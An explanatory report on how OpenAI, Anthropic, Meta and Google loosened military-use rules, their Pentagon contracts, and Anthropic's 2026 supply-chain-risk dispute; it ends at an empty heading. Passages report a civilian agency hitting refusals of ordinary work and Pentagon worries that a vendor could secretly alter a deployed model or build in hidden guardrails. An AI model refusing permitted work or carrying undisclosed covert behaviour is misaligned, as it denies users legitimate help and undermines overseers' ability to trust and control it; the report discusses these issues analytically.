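# Frontier AI companies and the US military, 2024–2025: policy changes and contracts

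## What did the companies' rules on military use say, and how did they change?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Until 2024, most of them restricted military use of their technology. OpenAI and Meta prohibited it outright, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic barred its customers from weapons work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all four loosened or dropped those limits. By July 2025, they had signed agreements with defence contractors and with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

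Most of these limits were in usage policies, the rules a company sets on what customers may do with its model. Meta calls its version an acceptable use policy. Each company enforces its own policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for instance, lets the company warn a user, slow down their access or cut it off. A company can also rewrite its policy or agree to different terms with a particular customer.

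Developers also build safeguards into the model itself, separate from their rules for users. In a reply to the human rights group Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) distinguished its restrictions on commercial users from the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. A company can therefore lift its written ban on military use and still sell a model that refuses many military requests, or keep a ban that it has little practical means of enforcing.

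### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Google wrote its rule first, under pressure from its own staff. It had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 calling on chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* puts the number of signatures at more than 4,000. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract. Within days, Pichai published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

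That document, *AI at Google: our principles*, set out seven objectives and listed four categories under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury; surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"; and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Google made an exception to the first where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

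This promise covered what Google itself would design or deploy, so it was a different kind of rule from a usage policy. It also left room for military work. Directly below the list, Google promised to keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Whether the list would have ruled out Maven is debatable. Software that sorts drone footage does not obviously have injury as its principal purpose, but an AFP article in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), described the project as research into helping weapons systems identify targets.

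### Four changes, January 2024 to February 2025

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. In the version posted that day, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change, and its changelog entry referred only to clearer and more service-specific guidance. The public learned of the deletion two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of both versions.

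OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use, though on paper its weapons ban grew slightly, from developing weapons to developing or using them. A military office that wanted ChatGPT's help with procurement paperwork would have broken the old rule, but could reasonably have argued that the new one allowed it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording could leave room for supporting military operations as long as nobody was developing weapons in a narrow sense.

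OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said that nobody, including the military, could use the company's tools to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property, but he declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a further statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, the company added communications surveillance to the forbidden uses. It also said that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools to protect open-source software, and that the old policy had left it unclear whether "military" ruled out such work. That is a fair reason to amend the rule but a weaker reason to delete the category, since OpenAI could have written an exception for cybersecurity and kept the rest.

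Anthropic had no general ban on military use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, prohibited customers from designing, marketing, helping distribute or using weapons. It also prohibited businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications", which it listed alongside facial recognition and predictive policing in a rule against covert tracking.

Anthropic changed its rules in its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024 and allowed the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate. Later that month, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human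 trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough that diplomats might have time to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. At that stage, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier on Anthropic's own scale of model risk.

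In June 2024, Anthropic also dropped "utilize" from its weapons rule, which then covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. The company does not seem to have meant the edit to permit using them, because it still listed "the design or use of weapons" among its restrictions when it announced the exceptions.

Meta kept its ban on military use but exempted particular users. Anyone can download its Llama models for free if they accept its terms. The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", espionage or weapon development. On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama for military purposes. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) lists more than a dozen such agencies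 and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A Meta spokesperson said the company would also share the models with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand), the Deccan Herald reported.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the new position in a blog post. He wrote that Meta backed "responsible and ethical uses", such as tracking terrorist activities and improving cybersecurity. In the Deccan Herald's account, he set no limit on the exempt agencies comparable to OpenAI's remaining ban on weapons. Meta's ban was the hardest of the four to enforce, because the company cannot switch off a model that somebody has already copied. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese research institutions with government ties had used Llama to build software for the People's Liberation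 Army. Meta replied that it had not authorised the Chinese government to use Llama for military purposes.

Google was the last of the companies to change its rules. On 4 February 2025 it removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The same day it published a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post did not mention the old promises, and journalists reported their removal. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the earlier page, while *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, cited an article in WIRED.

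Hassabis and Manyika wrote in a post that companies and governments with shared democratic values should create AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". When reporters asked about the missing passage, Google's spokespeople referred them to the post. The quoted statement of purpose doesn't show whether Google would now agree to build a targeting system.

OpenAI and Google, then, deleted text, while Anthropic and Meta left their prohibitions standing and made exceptions for chosen customers.

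| Company | Date | Old rule | New rule | Remaining limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development"; no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to harm oneself or others | Ban on developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | No weapons work or battlefield management; no general military ban | Same rules, but contracts with selected agencies may allow foreign intelligence analysis | Bans on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations |
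| Meta | 4 November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of Llama | Same ban, with an exemption for US agencies, their contractors and Five Eyes allies | Full ban for everyone else; "responsible and ethical uses" for exempt users |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms; other military work open | List removed; AI that "supports national security" | No specific pledge on weapons or surveillance |

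### The texts in 2026

OpenAI has kept its general ban on weapons and broadened it. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. They need OpenAI's review and approval for any national security or intelligence purpose. They also may not automate high-stakes actions in national security without human review, a rule that *Usage policies* (2025) already contained in similar words.

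OpenAI may grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to rules that apply to everyone else. For national security work, it judges those cases by principles released in July with OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In the principles, OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations as a category, nor does it rule out targeting, though it promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", or uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI's definition of appropriate judgment does not require a person to approve each action of a system, but it does require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of its use, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time.

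In August 2026, the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still banned military use. It did not mention the exemption, so anyone who read only the policy would conclude that the Pentagon was not allowed to use the model.

The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also bans both software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the mounting of weapons on drones. The policy still lists battlefield management as a banned surveillance use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest edits, in force since 12 November, as clarifications of existing rules. The company kept its June 2024 clause on government contracts word for word, so the longer list of prohibitions does not necessarily bind a government customer.

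### Which of the changes were reversals?

The word "reversal" implies that a company refused military work and later accepted it. It describes Meta best, but only for the users Meta exempted; the rule stayed the same for everyone else. On 4 November 2024, American defence contractors gained permission to use Llama for military projects.

OpenAI described its 2024 deletion as a clarification. That was partly fair, given the doubt about the DARPA work, but the edit also ended the general ban on military use while keeping weapons off limits. There is a stronger case from 2026 that OpenAI reversed its position overall. In January 2024, its spokesperson ruled out any use of the tools to injure people, but by July 2026 the company was willing to consider requests that involve targeting.

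Google reversed a pledge on weapons and surveillance. It had not refused military work in 2018, and withdrawing its promise not to build weapons did not commit it to building them. xAI has no known ban on military use to reverse, though evidence about its early terms is lacking.

Anthropic had no military ban, and in 2024 it openly announced a narrow exception allowing a few agencies to use its AI for foreign intelligence analysis. It later supported far broader use. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the company supported all lawful national security uses of AI except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. This shift wasn't visible in Anthropic's public weapons rule, which has only grown longer since 2024, because the terms that matter for government customers are in their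 contracts.

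## What did the companies agree to do for the military, and for how much money?

In late 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their models to the military through contractors that already sold to the Pentagon. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed contracts directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, of which the Pentagon committed about 1% at signing.

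| Agreement | Product | Task | Route to the user | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and its contractor partners, November 2024 | Llama | Logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis | Contractors' own software | None; Llama is free |
| Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services, 7 November 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Analysis of large amounts of data | Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud | Unpublished |
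| OpenAI and Anduril, 4 December 2024 | OpenAI models | Assessment of drone threats | Anduril's counter-drone systems | Unpublished |
| CDAO with OpenAI, 16 June 2025; with Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 July 2025 | Frontier models and engineering help | Prototypes for combat and office work | Joint work with Pentagon staff | $200 million ceiling and $1,999,998 committed at signing, for each company |

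### Llama and the defence contractors

To sell software to an intelligence agency, a company needs security accreditation for the computers that will hold the agency's data, and people who understand government purchasing. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that firms that already met these requirements had an advantage. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* cites the same advantage to explain why Meta and Anthropic relied on contractors.

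That article lists 14 partners for Llama, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and consultancies such as Booz Allen and Deloitte. Meta did not sell them anything in the ordinary sense, and any government money went to whichever contractor built a product on the model.

Clegg gave three examples when he announced the exemption, and two of them resemble how an airline or a bank might use Llama. Oracle was using the model to synthesise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults and return planes to service sooner. Lockheed Martin had added it to its "AI Factory", an in-house set of development tools, for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes.

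The third example, Defense Llama, was closer to combat. It can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, made it by fine-tuning Llama 3 (training the finished model further) on specialised material for national security work. Scale offers it to government users through its own platform, Donovan. A contractor can adapt its downloaded copy of Llama and run it on a closed network without further involvement from Meta.

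### How Claude reaches an intelligence analyst

Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude 3 and 3.5. Palantir sells data analysis software to governments and companies. The agencies would use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, which connects an organisation's records to a language model. The partners described the tasks in general terms, such as processing large amounts of complex data quickly and identifying patterns and trends.

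Anthropic trains the model, Palantir provides the software analysts use, and AWS provides cloud servers accredited at Impact Level 6. That is the Pentagon's security rating for systems that hold data classified up to Secret, one step below Top Secret.

Suppose an analyst wants a summary of the past month's reports on a port. She types the request into Palantir's software, which finds the reports she has permission to read and sends them to Claude with her request. Claude, running on the AWS servers, drafts a summary, and Palantir's software displays it. The reports stay on the classified system, and the analyst doesn't need an Anthropic account.

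Palantir, Anthropic and AWS announced a partnership but did not publish its terms. Most likely, the agency pays Palantir for the platform, and Palantir has separate agreements with Anthropic for the model and with AWS for the servers. But an agency might also pay AWS directly for its cloud, and there is no public record of who pays Anthropic or how much.

This route was in use before Anthropic signed with the CDAO. In July 2025, Anthropic said that Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, and that agencies were running Claude Gov, its versions of the model for national security customers, on AWS infrastructure. The $200 million figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the military used Claude or what it paid for that use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's later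 fast-tracked migration from Claude to other companies' systems.

### OpenAI and Anduril's counter-drone project

OpenAI and Anduril announced on 4 December 2024 that they would work together on counter-drone systems. Anduril builds drones, sensors and the software that links them, and the partnership was OpenAI's first major one with an arms maker.

In such a system, radar, cameras and radio receivers detect an object in the air. Software merges their readings into a single track and estimates what the object is, where it is heading and whether it is a threat. An operator then decides how to respond, for example by jamming the drone's radio link or launching an interceptor. The operator often has very little time, and several drones may arrive at once.

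The companies' joint announcement placed OpenAI's models in the middle of this sequence, where they would synthesise time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on operators and improve operators' awareness of the situation. Anduril would supply training data from its library on drone threats and counter-drone operations. The companies described no role for the models in aiming or firing, and OpenAI maintained that the project was consistent with its ban on weapons work.

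That distinction is less clear in practice. An operator with seconds to respond will rely heavily on the software's assessment, so a model that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an attacking drone could contribute to a decision to shoot it down, even if the model doesn't control the interceptor.

The companies did not publish a price or a delivery date. It is unclear whether the military ever fielded a system from the partnership.

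### The four Pentagon contracts

The CDAO, which the Pentagon created in 2022 by merging several AI offices, signed with OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and with the other three companies a month later. The office used a prototype "other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts.

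A prototype agreement pays a company to develop and test something. It can also lead to a much larger sale, because the Pentagon may award a follow-on production contract without a new competition. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the daily notice that announced OpenAI's award, also lists a contract awarded this way. It pays the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners.

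The Pentagon described the AI companies' work in very broad terms. According to the notice, OpenAI was to develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means office functions such as purchasing and personnel. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) has almost the same sentence for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting entity, since the CDAO (2025) named xAI as the remaining winner that day.

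The CDAO's press release was somewhat more specific, saying that the companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows". These are tasks that a model carries out in several steps with software tools. A chatbot can tell a supply officer how to order a spare part, but an agent with access to the right systems could search the inventory, compare delivery dates, fill in the order and send it to her for approval. In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), a CDAO official described similarly modest uses, and the reporter compared the agents to virtual personal assistants for mundane tasks. But the CDAO never limited the work to such tasks, and its release also mentioned "warfighting domains" and intelligence.

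The companies' own announcements add some detail:

- OpenAI offered custom models for national security, with healthcare for service members and cyber defence among the possible uses, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.
- Anthropic planned to work with Pentagon staff to find promising uses, then build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. It would also help defence experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI.
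- Google offered infrastructure as well as models, including its own AI chips and "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. TechRepublic reported that these systems had authorisation for Secret and Top Secret data. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public sector business, presented the award as part of a long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon, seven years after the company had decided to leave Project Maven.
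- xAI said that it would build custom models for national security customers, make them available in classified settings and provide engineers with government clearance, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Most military staff could use commercial AI models without waiting for these prototypes. In the same release, the CDAO said that it was already providing such models through an Army service and existing data platforms, including Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon later added a general portal for generative AI. It offered Google's Gemini first and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

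### What the Pentagon committed to pay

The June 2025 notice on OpenAI's contract lists a value of $200,000,000. This is the contract's ceiling, the most that the government may spend under it. The government "obligated", or legally committed, $1,999,998 of that at the time of award.

$1,999,998 ÷ $200,000,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

At signing, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, with the option to spend up to $198 million more. Breaking Defense reported the guaranteed amount but contrasted the award with big IT contracts that advertise huge sums and guarantee only a small percentage. OpenAI's award also guaranteed only a small percentage, about 1%. It did differ in schedule, since the Pentagon expected OpenAI to finish in about a year, while some of those IT contracts run for a decade.

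The Pentagon obligated the same sum to each of the other three companies. Across all four contracts, it committed $7,999,992 at signing, against combined ceilings of $800 million. Breaking Defense noted in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* that the total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option on every contract. The $800 million is therefore an upper limit on spending under these four agreements, and reporting it as income would be a mistake.

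Public records contain little information about later spending. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry for the OpenAI agreement in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists total obligations of $1,999,999 as of 31 March 2026, one dollar more than nine months earlier. By then, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. HigherGov's entries for the other agreements (*HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase) date from August 2025, too early to show later payments.

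The one-dollar increase is odd because OpenAI and the Pentagon had substantially expanded the work by then. The new tasks may have come with no new money, but it seems at least as likely that the Pentagon paid for classified work through another agreement or left the payments out of public databases. The OpenAI figure is best read as the minimum the Pentagon has committed under this contract.

Other parts of the military buy from these companies separately. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records a one-year agreement from October 2025 in which US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training". That is more than the publicly recorded commitment to OpenAI under the contract with a headline value of $200 million.

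### What the released contract papers add

The best evidence about the work comes from more than 400 pages of documents from the four CDAO contracts and their amendments, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The prototypes had to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the possible applications included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

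Much of the work the Pentagon ordered was advisory. All four companies agreed to comment on its plans for adopting AI, to brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

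The Pentagon could in turn give the companies briefings on military missions and threats, its plans for future AI adoption, and test datasets built around its own needs. According to the contracts, this exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This differs from an ordinary software licence, in which the customer takes the product more or less as it comes. The exchange also gave the companies something of value beyond the $2 million, since a developer can't easily find out from public sources where its model fails at military work.

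The companies also had to forecast the risks of their next models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest because the companies would be judging the dangers of their own products. She preferred independent assessments. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon treats the forecasts as its main safety check, but weaker if officials use them alongside their own testing, since a developer usually knows about an unreleased model before anyone else does.

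Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, went further, telling The Intercept that the terms had company engineers working in lockstep with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contracts clearly show close cooperation, but the purposes she listed are harder to confirm from the passages The Intercept quoted. Those passages use "warfighting" and "autonomous systems", which could cover anything from an armed drone to a program that schedules supply flights.

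On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government staff set up and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. When OpenAI announced the agreement, it described these engineers as security-cleared.

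The Pentagon redacted many of the passages that would show what the companies are building. Amendments added new deliverables as the project grew, but the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted an entire section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but when it published in September 2026, it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

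OpenAI and the Pentagon say that two of the released documents, which concern how often the model may refuse military requests, were drafts that the government handed over by mistake. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed contract was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The dispute does not affect the original 2025 agreements, but it is a reason for caution about the amendments.

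## Who decides how the military may use the models?

An AI company can limit how the military uses its model by writing restrictions into the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or monitoring users and stepping in when they break the rules. A contract term works if the military obeys it or the company can find out about a breach. Trained refusals work without monitoring, but the company has to decide on them before delivery, and the model may also refuse requests that the company would have allowed. Monitoring requires the company to see what users are doing, which is hard on a classified network.

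### The limits on Claude Gov

Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed account of how these limits worked. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California compared Claude Gov with the commercial version of Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026.

Commercial Claude has all three kinds of limit, including safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes stop it. Claude Gov's monitoring is much weaker. It records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts.

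Lin did not specify which trained refusals Anthropic left in Claude Gov, though the model seems to refuse less than commercial Claude. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, ran into refusals in 2025 while using commercial Claude. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

The usage policy for Pentagon platforms was also looser than the public one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike on its own. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

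A Claude model doesn't change after installation, and on Pentagon systems Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

Day to day, the Pentagon controlled how it used Claude Gov. If an intelligence officer had used the model to sift through data on millions of Americans, Anthropic would have had no direct way to notice. The bans probably still had some effect, since government lawyers tend to take contract terms seriously. The Pentagon cared enough about them to spend months trying to remove them.

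### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

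From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a department-wide rule.

The talks became more tense after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael later wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested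 there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in the Northern District of California order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second treats as essential a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

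Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred everyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to military work.

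Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors' work for the department.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes (Mayer Brown, 2026), and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the presidential ban, Hegseth's order and one designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference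 in military procurement "during an active military conflict".

The removal therefore continued, and Vincent later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. But news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Reliability, surveillance and the veto

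Anthropic based its argument about weapons largely on reliability. Language models make mistakes that their developers did not intend and can't always predict, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. A person can correct a bad summary before anyone relies on it, but there may be nobody able to stop a model that picks the wrong target and fires. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company was drawing on its knowledge of how its own models fail, not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

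Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date because AI had changed what was possible, as Amodei wrote, "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If an agency lawfully holds location records, purchase histories and public social media posts, an analyst might need days to combine them into a profile of one person, and the time this takes protects almost everybody else. A model could do the same for millions of people without anyone breaking a law, so an "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent it. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

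The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

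Michael testified in a written declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Allowing exceptions would have loosened the ban, but a commander under missile attack would still have had to wait for the company's response. That is a serious objection to the arrangement, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession.

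Even if the Pentagon and Anthropic agreed to a contract that banned "mass surveillance", they could still disagree, possibly in the middle of an operation, about whether the ban covered a particular search. The Pentagon also can't fully inspect what Anthropic has trained a model to do. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the government's concern about undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's private view of morality.

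These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The same reasons are weaker grounds for barring contractors from using Claude, and they don't justify barring unrelated civilian agencies from using it. Anthropic's surveillance argument also has a practical weakness, because if the law doesn't protect Americans from AI surveillance, one supplier's contract won't do so for long. The Pentagon can use another company's model, and only Congress could set a limit that applied to all of them.

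### Two laws and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results partly because Congress had defined "supply chain risk" differently in the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 supply chain security law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
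| Technology | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its equipment. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and in her view that stubbornness did not make it an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment instead.

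Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and by denying it a hearing before the ban. She relied heavily on officials' statements. Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors.

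The appeals court interpreted the 2018 law much more broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without malicious purpose. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

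The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had awarded it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause.

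The timing doesn't show which court was right about the motive, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, since he tied the threat to the clause two days before that statement. But government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk, and the refusal alone is less likely to explain the designation. Lin's reading also better explains the breadth of the original ban. The appeals court was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and a contract dispute is a more plausible reason for that exclusion than for the original ban.

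### Is a trained refusal a form of manipulation?

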